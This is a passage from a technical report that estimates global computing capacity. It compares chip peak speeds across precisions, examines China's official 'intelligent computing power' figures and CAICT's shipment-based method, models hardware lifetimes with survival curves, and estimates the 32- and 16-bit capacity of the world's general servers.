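Comparing chips at 32-bit precision strongly favours older hardware, because it ignores the matrix units that perform nearly all the computation in training. Comparing them at 16 bits is fair if both old and new chips train at 16 bits, but slightly favours the old ones if the new ones could use 8.

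Bit-weighting favours chips that are fast only at high precision. Frontier's processor scores twice as high as it does at 16 bits because the weighting counts extra digits that training doesn't need.

H100-equivalents give old chips less weight than the other measures do, and they halve the V100's weight because it has no 8-bit mode. The A100 avoids this reduction because Epoch AI counts its mode for 8-bit whole numbers. That choice is generous to the A100, since developers use whole-number modes mainly to run finished models, yet Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

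The choice of rule hardly affects the A100, but it changes the weight of Frontier's processor by a factor of 30. For hardware outside frontier accelerators, the best common measure is 16-bit speed without sparsity, or 32-bit speed for chips that have nothing faster. Peak figures from here on use this measure unless otherwise noted. It could understate the advantage of new accelerators by up to a factor of two, though Schultheis and Alistarh's results suggest that the real error is nearer 1.5.

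### China's 1,882 exaFLOPS

On 21 April 2026, a vice-minister of China's industry ministry announced that the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared this figure with the total for Chinese machines in the TOP500, and reported that the 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS if measured at the precision the TOP500 uses.

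The ministry's figure is at 16 bits, as the World Internet Conference (2026) specifies, while the TOP500 uses 64. The conversion therefore assumes that the country's chips are between 8 and 16 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. HPL consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so the right 64-bit speed is that of the matrix units where a chip has them:

- H100: 989 ÷ 67 ≈ 15, which gives 127 EFLOPS
- A100: 312 ÷ 19.5 = 16, which gives 118 EFLOPS
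- The accelerator in a Chinese supercomputer called CNIS: 470 ÷ 32.7 ≈ 14, which gives 131 EFLOPS

The CNIS speeds come from *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). The figures for all three chips support the bottom of the range, and none of the chips has a ratio close to the 8 used for the top.

Even 120 EFLOPS is probably too high, because designers of AI chips increasingly leave out 64-bit circuits. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and about 1 TFLOP/s at 64 bits. A million H20s would add 148 EFLOPS to the ministry's total but only about 1 EFLOPS at the 64-bit precision used by the TOP500. The TOP500 also ranks machines by measured speed, and this year's ten fastest reached between 51% and 82% of their peak speeds.

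The 6,000-fold ratio implies that China's listed machines totalled only about 0.3 EFLOPS. Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their best machines, so the list was a poor measure of what the country owned. LineShine alone added 2.2 EFLOPS in June 2026. The ministry's March figure is about 750 times the new total of about 2.5 EFLOPS. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in November.

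Changes of precision may also explain a jump in the official series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gave 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power for the end of 2024, without stating a precision. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gave 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, almost nine times as much. The total then grew 2.8-fold over the next year, to the 2,185 EFLOPS at 16 bits that Xinhua (2026) reported for June 2026. At that slower pace, the figure for the end of 2024 would have been about 470 EFLOPS at 16 bits. The ministry probably switched from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds between those first two dates, and anyone who reads the series as growth will overestimate how fast China has been building.

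The 16-bit figure is the relevant one for AI training. It equals the combined peak speed of about 1.9 million H100s, or half that many if the ministry counted sparse speeds.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it from memory. The roofline model expresses this limit as

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

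Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does on each byte it fetches from memory. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 990 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so a program must do at least 295 operations on each byte to keep the chip fully busy.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2n³ operations. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the program does n/3 operations per byte. With 4,096 rows, that is 1,365 operations per byte, and the H100's arithmetic speed sets the limit. With 300 rows, it is 100, and memory bandwidth limits the chip to 335 TFLOP/s, a third of its peak. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers involves about one operation per byte, which limits the chip to 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of peak.

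Training mostly involves large matrices because developers process thousands of words at once. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) treats arithmetic as the usual bottleneck in large-scale training. Other steps, such as updating the model's parameters, do little arithmetic per byte of data moved and leave the matrix units idle.

Older and cheaper hardware sometimes needs fewer operations per byte of data moved from memory to reach its peak speed, because its arithmetic is much slower. An RTX 4090 needs about 165 operations per byte, and Frontier's CPU needs only about 20. The H100 has about 16 times that CPU's memory bandwidth but about 240 times its 16-bit arithmetic speed. CPUs therefore compare best with accelerators on work limited by memory bandwidth, which is a small part of training.

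Matrix units make a processor more dependent on its memory. *SMEPilot* (2026) measured a chip whose ordinary cores reached 1.85 TFLOP/s and matrix units 2.92 TFLOP/s. The two could work together on large multiplications, but they shared about 250 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so using both increased the available arithmetic without increasing the bandwidth.

The effect is extreme on HPCG, a supercomputer benchmark that does little arithmetic per byte of data it moves. LineShine achieves 80% of its 64-bit peak on HPL but less than 1% on HPCG.

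Chips also run below their peak because they slow down when they reach their power or temperature limit. Schultheis and Alistarh trained models on four L40S cards, a professional model with a higher peak than the RTX 4090. The cards never reached that peak, apparently because of heat or power limits, and for small models they were only a little faster than four gaming cards. Laptops and phones have far less cooling than either type of card.

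Software can affect a chip's speed more than heat does. On four RTX 4090s, Schultheis and Alistarh raised training speed from 4,300 to 7,800 words or word fragments per second by changing how the cards exchanged data. The same change hardly helped the L40S cards, which can exchange data directly. *CUTEv2* (2026) found that existing software does not make full use of the matrix units in processors from Intel, IBM and Apple. A government using unfamiliar hardware would start with software that similarly underuses it, and would need skilled engineers to tune that software.

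### Measured utilisation

The standard measure for training is model FLOP utilisation:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's active parameters. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, uses two of these, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, uses the other four. This count excludes arithmetic that the chip repeats to save memory.

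The precision chosen for the peak can also distort this measure. *Format-Aware Fusion* divides its 4-bit training speed by a 16-bit peak and notes that the result can exceed 100%.

For accelerators, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% of peak, and lists 46% for PaLM, a Google model from 2022. Recent runs can fall well short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of the 16-bit peak for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including slow periods after restarts. Newer chips are harder to keep busy because their arithmetic is so fast.

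Gaming cards did better in Schultheis and Alistarh's tests. With 16-bit training, one to four RTX 4090s in a single machine reached 59% to 81% of their peak, compared with 37% to 44% for the L40S cards. A cheaper card, the RTX 5060 Ti, reached 78% to 85%. It has about a third of the 4090's arithmetic speed but exchanges data with the rest of the computer just as fast, so it spends less time waiting. These results required specially written software. A widely used alternative was half as fast with a 14-billion-parameter model on four cards, which works out to about 33% of peak.

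There is less evidence for processors, because hardly anyone trains large models on them. *Breaking the Training Barrier* describes the best recent case, in which a model of the forces between atoms was trained on all of LineShine. The training run sustained 21% of the machine's 32-bit peak, including start-up time, after software tuning that made each training step up to five times as fast. Language models may reach a higher percentage because their arithmetic is more regular, while ordinary servers may reach a lower one because they lack LineShine's high-bandwidth memory.

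The researchers also trained the model on CNIS, where they sustained 26% of the machine's 32-bit peak, or 3.6% of its 16-bit peak. A utilisation figure is therefore useful only alongside the peak it refers to.

The discounts below are judgements based on these results. They apply to the common measure of peak speed and cover one device or a few in one machine. They do not include losses from linking many machines together.

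| Hardware | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Gaming cards | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Processors | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The low figure for processors accounts for software leaving their matrix units partly idle. With the central values, an H100 sustains about 400 TFLOP/s, an RTX 4090 about 80 and Frontier's processor about 0.8. Replacing one H100 would therefore take five RTX 4090s or nearly 500 of Frontier's processors.

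## From yearly sales to working machines

Nobody keeps a register of the world's working computers, but market researchers do estimate how many of them manufacturers sell each year. Most recent estimates of computing capacity therefore start from sales and work forward:

installed capacity = sum over past years of (units sold × speed per unit that year × share still working)

AI Impacts' 2023 estimate of GPUs used the spending version of this formula.

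Each machine has to be counted at the speed for the year it was sold, because it doesn't get faster with age. The informal count of graphics cards from about 2021 instead gave five years of cards the same speed. If unit sales are flat and speed rises 30% a year, applying the latest speed to all five years gives a total 58% too high.

The share of machines still working is the hardest part of the formula to measure, because manufacturers rarely learn when owners throw them away.

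### Three survival curves

The simplest assumption is that every machine works until a fixed age, say six years, and then stops. A researcher can then estimate the number of working machines by adding up the last six years of sales.

AI Impacts assumed that GPU lifetimes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of six years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Under that assumption, about two-thirds of GPUs stop working between the ages of 4.5 and 7.5, and few fail much earlier or last a decade.

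Engineers who study reliability often use a Weibull curve instead:

share still working at age a = exp(−(a/λ)^k)

Here λ is the age by which 63% of machines have stopped working, and k determines how the risk of failure changes with age. If k is 1, an old machine is as likely to fail in the next month as a new one. A k above 1 means the risk rises as machines wear out, while a k below 1 means the risk is highest early on, when manufacturing defects cause failures. Real hardware can have both problems, but a single Weibull curve can't represent a risk that falls at first and rises later.

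The table gives the share of machines still working at each age under the three assumptions, all with an average life of six years. The Weibull curve has a k of 2.

| Age in years | Fixed lifetime | Normal distribution | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% | 58% |
| 7 | 0% | 25% | 34% |
| 9 | 0% | 2% | 17% |

The three curves give similar totals despite their very different shapes. If the capacity sold grows 30% a year and the average machine enters service halfway through its year of sale, installed capacity is 3.44 times the latest year's sales with a fixed lifetime, 3.36 times with the normal distribution and 3.14 times with the Weibull curve. The Weibull total is the lowest because early failures remove recent, fast machines, and the old machines still in service are too slow to make up for them. The highest total is less than 10% above the lowest,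 and an error in the average lifetime can change the result much more than the choice of curve.

### CAICT's six-year sum

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, estimates the world's computing capacity by assuming a fixed lifetime for servers. It separates general capacity, which comes from ordinary servers, from "intelligent" capacity, which comes from servers with AI accelerators, and counts supercomputers as a third category. For each of the first two, it multiplies each year's shipments by the average speed of that year's servers and adds up the results for the last six years. For supercomputers, it relies mainly on the TOP500 list, supplemented by manufacturers' data.

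CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) treats six years of server shipments as close to the number of servers in existence. It uses six years because asset allocation standards, which set how long an organisation should keep its equipment, generally give servers that service life. CAICT did not derive the figure from a sample of servers.

The 2021 edition put the world total at 429 EFLOPS for 2020. The next edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), put it at 615 EFLOPS for 2021. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a successor to those white papers, gives 1,397 EFLOPS for 2023. The newest total, 4,495 EFLOPS for June 2025, comes from *2026年全球算力规模保持高速稳定增长【组图】* by the Chinese market-research firm Qianzhan, which attributes the figure to CAICT. The table breaks these totals down in EFLOPS.

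| Date | General | AI | Supercomputing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 313 | 107 | 9 | 429 |
| 2021 | 369 | 232 | 14 | 615 |
| 2023 | 497 | 875 | 25 | 1,397 |
| June 2025 | 597 | 3,846 | 52 | 4,495 |

General servers' share of total capacity fell from 73% to 13% in under five years, although their own capacity nearly doubled. Their capacity grew about 16% a year from 2021 to 2023 and 13% a year since, while AI capacity grew about 2.7-fold a year over the most recent period.

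The jump in AI capacity between 2020 and 2021 may partly reflect a change in method. CAICT added up shipments of accelerator chips in its first edition and shipments of AI servers in its second. The 44% growth it reported in the overall total is consistent with a 2020 baseline of 429 EFLOPS, the figure it had already published, so either the two methods agreed for 2020 or CAICT did not recalculate that year.

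CAICT gives its totals for 2020 to 2023 at 32-bit precision, after converting the AI and supercomputing parts. For AI chips, "32-bit" could mean either the ordinary cores or the much faster matrix units. The size of the newest total, 3,846 EFLOPS, suggests the matrix units. Reaching it would take 57 million H100s at the 67 TFLOP/s of their ordinary cores, or about 7.8 million at the 495 TFLOP/s of their matrix units. The lower number is far more believable. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, by October 2025, not counting sales to China. Other companies' chips can't plausibly fill the gap to 57 million.

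If CAICT did use that speed, its AI total would roughly double on the common 16-bit measure, to about 7,700 EFLOPS. The general total would change much less, because most server processors are no faster at 16 bits than at 32. The world's general servers have a combined peak speed of 597 EFLOPS, equal to that of about 600,000 H100s.

### What CAICT leaves out

CAICT's totals cover large, concentrated computing. They exclude personal computers, phones and other devices at the edge of the network, according to a footnote in the 2021 edition. Subtracting the AI part from the total therefore doesn't show how much hardware exists outside frontier accelerators.

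The omission is large. The same edition equates 1 EFLOPS with about 250,000 mainstream two-processor servers or two million mainstream notebook computers. A billion such notebooks would provide 500 EFLOPS, more than CAICT's entire world total for 2020. This is only illustrative, because many computers are weaker than a mainstream notebook and gaming PCs are far stronger, but it puts the combined power of personal computers on the same scale as that of the world's servers.

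Some hardware may also be counted twice, because the servers and accelerators in supercomputers could appear in both the shipment data and the TOP500. Even if all of them did, the error would be under 3% in every year of the table.

### What a sharp cut-off does

CAICT's method counts each server in full for six years and then removes it from the total. The total therefore includes servers that broke in their second year and omits servers that still work in their eighth, two errors that partly cancel. The cut-off also makes the total sensitive to unusual years, because all the servers bought in a year of heavy buying drop out at once.

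China's own figures allow a check. CAICT calculates that suppliers shipped 21.9 million general servers and 1.14 million AI servers in China in the six years to 2023, or about 23 million. The same edition cites the National Data Administration as saying that Chinese data centres had more than 25 million servers in use at the end of that year. If both sources define a server the same way, at least two million of those in use must have been more than six years old. The true number would be higher, because some of the 23 million had surely failed and others were in offices rather than data centres.

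Old servers make up a smaller share of total capacity than of the number of machines. If the capacity sold grows 13% a year, extending the count from six years of sales to seven raises the total by 11%. If it grows 30% a year, the increase is 6%.

CAICT's shipment-based estimate of China's computing capacity in 2023 is 435 EFLOPS, nearly twice the 230 EFLOPS that the industry ministry reported in the country's computing facilities, with both figures at 32 bits. The two server counts differ by less than a tenth, so a method can seem much more accurate when judged by the number of machines than by their capacity.

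The assumed lifetime of servers can't explain this gap. Of CAICT's 435 EFLOPS, general servers make up 140 and AI servers 289. If every general server were in the ministry's facilities, those facilities would have only about 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity, less than a third of what CAICT calculates from shipments. CAICT reports that AI capacity grew 62% that year. If it had grown at that rate every year, halving the assumed life of AI servers from six years to three would cut their total by only 19%.

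Most of the gap must have other causes. The ministry may have rated accelerators at a slower speed or missed AI servers outside the facilities it surveys, and some servers may have been in warehouses. Another official figure is also low. China's National Data Administration published 90 EFLOPS of AI capacity for the end of 2024, far below CAICT's figure for a year earlier. Shipment totals count what buyers received, and a government that wanted to use the machines would still have to find them and switch them on.

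### When lifetime matters

The effect of the assumed lifetime depends on how fast sales are growing. If the capacity sold grows 1.3-fold a year and the latest year counts as 1, the year before contributes 1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.77, and the four years before that contribute 0.59, 0.46, 0.35 and 0.27. With a six-year life, the total is 3.4 times the latest year's sales. With a three-year life, it is 2.4 times, almost a third less.

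If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, sales in earlier years were 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on times the latest year's. The total is 1.66 times the latest year's sales if machines last six years and 1.56 times if they last three, a difference of 6%. Even if no machine ever stopped working, the total would only reach 1.67 times the latest year's sales.

The table gives installed capacity as a multiple of the latest year's sales. The 1.13-fold row matches the recent growth of general servers in CAICT's data.

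| Yearly growth in capacity sold | Three-year life | Six-year life | Eight-year life | Nothing ever stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13-fold | 2.67 | 4.52 | 5.42 | 8.69 |
| 1.3-fold | 2.36 | 3.44 | 3.80 | 4.33 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Fast growth of this kind has happened in practice. 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report for the Xinhua news agency that China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% (about 2.5-fold) in a year. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware grew even faster for a while. In Epoch AI's data, it rose from $11.3 billion in the company's 2023 financial year to $38.9 billion in 2024 and $102.3 billion in 2025, and the first three quarters of the 2026 financial year added another $111 billion. The 2023 financial year accounts for only 4% of the revenue over the whole period, and for a smaller share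 of the computing power, since older chips deliver less per dollar.

This is why Epoch AI can start its count of Nvidia's chips in 2022. It considers a lifespan of three to six years likely and argues that, because sales have grown so fast, chips from 2022 onwards make up a very large majority of those still in use. Starting in 2022 is reasonable for estimating the total number of AI chips, but it is a poor way to count those outside the frontier because it omits nearly all of Nvidia's V100s, older accelerators that fall below the usual performance threshold.

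Lifetime is therefore a minor question for frontier accelerators and a serious one for servers, PCs and older chips.

### How long hardware lasts

The best evidence on GPU failure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer built from CPUs and GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) covers Titan's 18,688 GPUs over about six years of productive use, or more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. It uses survival analysis, a set of statistical methods from medicine that can handle subjects who are still alive when a study ends. Averaging only the lifetimes of GPUs that had failed would badly underestimate the typical lifetime, because it would leave out the GPUs that lasted longest.

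The study of Titan's GPUs found that their reliability depended strongly on how well heat escaped, which depended on the details of the cooling system and how the laboratory scheduled jobs. Titan's operators had to rework the GPU assemblies twice and the circuit boards once, so the record includes faults that other machines may not share. Dividing the record's 100,000 GPU-years by Titan's 18,688 GPU positions gives about 5.4 years of service per position, but this is not the lifespan of a GPU, because operators replaced failed GPUs.

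Titan's GPUs were all one model, housed in one building and running under heavy load nearly all the time. A gaming card used for two hours an evening is under less strain, though its case is probably dustier. The study supports using a survival curve that allows for early failures, but it can't establish the average lifespan of hardware worldwide.

Cloud companies' accounts also show how long they expect to use their servers, because they spread the cost of a server over that period and have to declare its length. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its figure from three years to four in 2021 and to six in 2023. Microsoft went from four years to six in its 2023 financial year. Meta adopted five and a half years for most of its servers in January 2025. Amazon moved to six years in 2024, then went back to five for some of its servers at the start of 2025, citing the faster pace of AI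 development.

These companies own millions of servers and know when they remove them, so their figures are some evidence of how long servers last. But they also have a reason to choose long lives, because spreading the cost over more years raises the profit they report today, and most of their changes lengthened the lives. Amazon's later decision to shorten them is stronger evidence because it went against that incentive, but it reflects how quickly new chips make old ones uneconomic rather than how quickly old ones break.

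Replacement cycles can also be estimated by dividing the number of machines in use by yearly shipments. China's 25 million data-centre servers were equal to about 5.9 years of shipments at the 2023 rate of 4.2 million a year. That would be the average life if shipments had been constant, but they had been rising, so the average is somewhat longer. Although this estimate comes from physical counts, it is close to the six years in CAICT's rule and in the cloud companies' accounts.

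### Failed, retired, resold or stored

A server that fails beyond repair leaves the world's stock, but one that its owner retires may still work. Cloud companies retire servers when newer ones would earn more from the same space and electricity. A government short of computing power would not retire them for that reason. The company may destroy the old machine, strip it for parts or sell it, and that determines whether anyone else can use it.

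A resold machine stays in the world total but can move to another country. A count based on shipments still assigns it to the country that first bought it, so for hardware with a large second-hand market, national totals are less reliable than the world total.

Working devices left in storage are mainly a problem with consumer devices. People often buy a new phone or laptop while the old one still works and put the old one in a drawer. A survey of how often people replace their phones measures the time between purchases, which can be much shorter than the life of the phone. A stored device counts as part of the installed base as this report defines it, because it exists and works, but its battery may be weak and nobody except its owner knows where it is.

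Accounting lives and replacement cycles tend to be shorter than the time hardware keeps working, while a sum of shipments includes machines that failed early or were destroyed. Six years is a sensible central estimate for a server's working life, with a plausible range of four to eight. At 13% growth, that range puts the capacity of the world's general servers in mid-2025 between about 440 and 720 EFLOPS, which includes CAICT's figure of 597. For AI accelerators growing 2.5-fold a year, the same range of lifetimes changes the total by about 2%.

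## Servers and cloud companies' processor fleets

About 80 million servers without AI accelerators are in service at the end of 2026. Their combined peak speed is roughly 630 EFLOPS at 32 bits, close to CAICT's world total for general servers, and about 3,000 EFLOPS at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is higher mostly because about a fifth of the servers have Intel processors with matrix units. Both totals are rough, especially the 16-bit one, because analysts disagree about how many servers exist and nobody publishes what is inside them.

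### How many servers manufacturers sell

IDC, a market-research firm, publishes revenue and average prices for each type of server, which together imply the number sold. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that manufacturers earned $166.3 billion from servers in the second quarter of 2026, including $87.4 billion from servers with GPUs and $27.5 billion from servers with other accelerators. The remaining $51.4 billion, at nearly $13,000 per server, implies sales of about 4 million servers without accelerators in three months. The same calculation gives about 3.4 million for a year earlier.

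Gartner counted 2.94 million servers of all kinds for the second quarter of 2025 (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Market Share*), while IDC's figures imply at least 3.9 million. For the whole of 2025, DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese research firm, counted 15.6 million servers, while figures from MIC, another Taiwanese institute, imply 14.4 million (Taipei Times, 2026).

Part of the disagreement arises because cloud companies' purchases are hard to count. Analysts mostly survey companies in the market, and the largest cloud companies are hardly willing to disclose what they buy (Hintemann, Hinterholzer and Konrat 2024, *Server stock data*). Those companies also order many of their servers directly from contract manufacturers, so the sales don't pass through a brand such as Dell. DIGITIMES counts mainboards instead, which includes more of these orders.

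Analysts also disagree about what an AI server is. MIC expects AI servers to make up 4.6 million of the 16.6 million servers sold in 2026, or 28%. Tech Channel News' *Next wave of cloud and AI adoption to drive demand* forecasts 17%. The difference may be because some firms count servers that run AI models on ordinary processors as AI servers. IDC's category is the most useful here because it excludes only servers sold with an accelerator inside, though it includes servers whose owners add a GPU later.

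Processor sales are a poor measure of server sales, because most servers have sockets for two processors. Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) puts sales of server processors at 8.13 million for the third quarter of 2026, while DIGITIMES expected just over 5 million servers that quarter. The number of processors per server is also changing. In the United States, one-socket machines made up 7% of server shipments in 2018, and Smith, Hubbard and colleagues expect about 30% in 2028 (*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, 2026).

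Many "server" processors aren't in ordinary servers. Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, includes chips for networking and storage equipment in its server total. TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises* reports that AMD had 34.5% of that total in the second quarter of 2026, but 46.4% when counting only the two companies' main lines, Intel's Xeon SP and AMD's EPYC. If nearly all of AMD's server chips are EPYCs, the main lines make up 34.5 ÷ 46.4, or 74%, of the processors Mercury counts. The rest are mostly smaller chips that add little computing power.

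### How many are in service

Hintemann and colleagues estimated the world's stock of servers in 2024 from seven analysts' sales figures. Their low, middle and high estimates were 63.3, 77.7 and 106.7 million, including AI servers, and they thought the true number was probably slightly above 80 million.

Later evidence makes both ends of that range unlikely. The high estimate uses the highest sales figures of the seven, from a 2021 DIGITIMES forecast that reached 20.7 million servers for 2024. DIGITIMES's newer figures put 2024 sales at only 14.9 million. The low estimate, a world total of 63.3 million, leaves too few servers for most of the world. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, and China's official count was over 25 million at the end of 2023. Those add up to about 56 million, which would leave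 about 7 million for Europe, Japan, India and everywhere else.

A current estimate has to exclude accelerated servers and add two more years of sales. IDC's figures suggest sales of about 13.5 million servers without accelerators in 2025 and 15.5 million in 2026. For each year from 2021 to 2024, 13 million is a reasonable figure, since it equals DIGITIMES' total for 2024 minus about two million accelerated servers. With the six-year working life from the previous section:

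4 × 13 million + 13.5 million + 15.5 million = 81 million

The estimate is 68 million servers if they last five years and 107 million if they last eight. A four-year life would give 55 million, but the United States and China alone had about 50 million servers without accelerators, so five years is a better lower limit.

Electricity use provides a rough check on the number of servers. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts data centres' consumption at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Servers took around 60% of that, an average of 28 gigawatts. Berkeley Lab's assumptions imply that a two-processor server from 2023 draws about 350 watts on average. Older and one-processor machines draw less, so 300 watts is a plausible average for all general servers. If accelerated servers used a quarter of the server power, the remaining 21 gigawatts would run about 71 million general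 servers. Six years of sales gives 78 million for the same date, which is close enough given how rough both calculations are.

### How fast each generation is

The table shows how much the peak speed of server processors has changed. It gives the speed of one processor in TFLOP/s, calculated from manufacturers' specifications with the peak-speed formula. The Intel and AMD figures are for mid-range models.

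| Processor | Year | Cores | 32-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Gold 6148 | 2017 | 20 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Intel Xeon Gold 6338 | 2021 | 32 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| AMD EPYC 7543 | 2021 | 32 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| AMD EPYC 9354 | 2022 | 32 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Intel Xeon Gold 6430 | 2023 | 32 | 4.3 | 69 |
| AMD EPYC 9555 | 2024 | 64 | 13 | 26 |
| Intel Xeon 6767P | 2025 | 64 | 9.8 | 157 |
| Amazon Graviton3 | 2022 | 64 | 5.3 | 21 |
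| Amazon Graviton4 | 2024 | 96 | 8.6 | 34 |
| Microsoft Cobalt 100 | 2024 | 128 | 7.0 | 28 |

32-bit speed has risen steadily, mostly through more cores and wider vectors. The two Intel models with 32 cores have nearly the same 32-bit speed, but the newer one is 17 times as fast at 16 bits because it has matrix units, which Intel calls Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). The AMD processors in the table have no matrix units, though those from 2022 onwards can process 16-bit numbers at up to twice their 32-bit speed.

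Amazon, Microsoft and Google design their own Arm-based processors. Amazon's Graviton3 and Graviton4 and Microsoft's Cobalt have instructions that multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers, at up to four times the 32-bit speed. Google's Axion uses the same core design as Graviton4, so it should be about as fast per core. On 16-bit work, these chips are much faster than older Xeons but much slower than Xeons with AMX.

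All of these are peak speeds at a chip's rated clock, and processors often slow down under heavy vector or matrix work. Ordinary processors need fewer operations per byte read from memory to reach their peak than AI chips do, but AMX removes that advantage. The Gold 6430 can read about 280 gigabytes per second from memory, so it needs around 245 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak, nearly as many as an H100.

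### How much of the fleet has matrix units

Manufacturers have sold about 55 million servers without accelerators since the start of 2023, when Intel introduced AMX. Intel's share of the two main processor lines was 53.6% in the second quarter of 2026 and higher in earlier years. Allowing for Arm servers, roughly 30 million of the 55 million probably have Intel processors.

Not all of the Intel servers sold since 2023 have AMX. Customers kept buying older Xeons after 2023, and Intel also sells server processors with many small cores and no matrix units. AMD's sales give some idea of how quickly a new generation takes over. PC Gamer's *AMD's desktop CPU market share climbs almost 10 percent from last year* quotes Mercury as saying that fifth-generation EPYCs passed half of AMD's server revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, a little over a year after their launch. Their share of units was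 probably lower, because new chips cost more. If a little over half of the Intel servers sold since 2023 have AMX, there are 16 million of them, or 20% of the servers in service. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

The share may not rise much further, because AMD is gaining customers. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD reached 35.5% of server processors in the third quarter of 2026.

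Arm servers are a smaller group. According to Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom*, Mercury put Arm's share of server processors at 13.2% in the first quarter of 2026. Much of the recent growth comes from Nvidia's Grace, which this count excludes because it sits beside the GPUs in AI systems. The cloud companies' own Arm chips are probably in about 5 million servers, though Mercury warns that its Arm estimates are less certain than its others.

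### The total for servers

The remaining input is the number of cores in a typical server. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) gives an average of about 50 cores per processor for ordinary servers, compared with about 150 in a database of unusually powerful ones. An average of 150 is hard to believe because the largest processor Intel or AMD sold in 2023 had 128 cores. Both averages are more likely cores per server, which would mean ordinary servers have about 25 cores per processor.

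On that reading, a typical new server in 2023 had 50 cores, and newer machines have raised the average to perhaps 65. If the figures really are per processor, the average is nearer 90. Each core performs about 120 GFLOP/s at 32 bits, averaged over the Intel, AMD and Arm machines in service. The 32-bit total is therefore

81 million servers × 65 cores × 120 × 10^9 FLOP/s ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s

At 16 bits, an Intel core with AMX performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle, or about 2,250 GFLOP/s at 2.2 GHz. At that rate, the 16 million servers with AMX provide about 2,340 EFLOPS. The other 65 million provide about 710 EFLOPS, assuming that newer AMD and Arm chips make this group 1.4 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32 bits. Together, the two groups provide about 3,000 EFLOPS.

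The next table shows how much each total changes when one input moves from its central value to its low or high value.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Effect at 32 bits | Effect at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working life, years | 5 | 6 | 8 | −12% to +20% | −2% to +4% |
| Cores per server | 50 | 65 | 90 | −23% to +38% | −23% to +38% |
| 32-bit speed per core, GFLOP/s | 100 | 120 | 140 | −17% to +17% | −17% to +17% |
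| Share of servers with AMX | 10% | 20% | 30% | none | −35% to +37% |

The 16-bit effect of speed per core assumes that AMX speed rises and falls with ordinary speed. Working life matters less than the number of servers suggests, because the oldest machines are slow and none of them has AMX. If the errors in the inputs are independent, they are unlikely to all point the same way, and the combined ranges in EFLOPS are:

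| Precision | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 450 | 630 | 950 |
| 16-bit | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,900 |

The 32-bit total depends most on the number of cores per server. The 16-bit total depends about equally on core count and the share of servers with AMX, but it depends more on whether anyone can use the matrix units. Without them, it would fall to about 860 EFLOPS.

At 13% annual growth, CAICT's 597 EFLOPS for mid-2025 would reach about 720 by the end of 2026, so the two 32-bit estimates agree fairly well. But CAICT's total is a poor guide to the same servers' 16-bit capacity, because the minority with AMX raise the world total almost fivefold.

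The servers' combined peak of 3,000 EFLOPS equals that of about 3 million H100s. At the 20% utilisation assumed earlier for processors, they would sustain 600 EFLOPS, the same as 1.5 million H100s at 40% utilisation. At the low estimate of 10%, they would sustain half as much. The low estimate may be more accurate for servers with AMX because their memory is slow relative to their arithmetic. Neither estimate allows for the losses from linking millions of servers together.

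### Who owns the servers, and how busy they are

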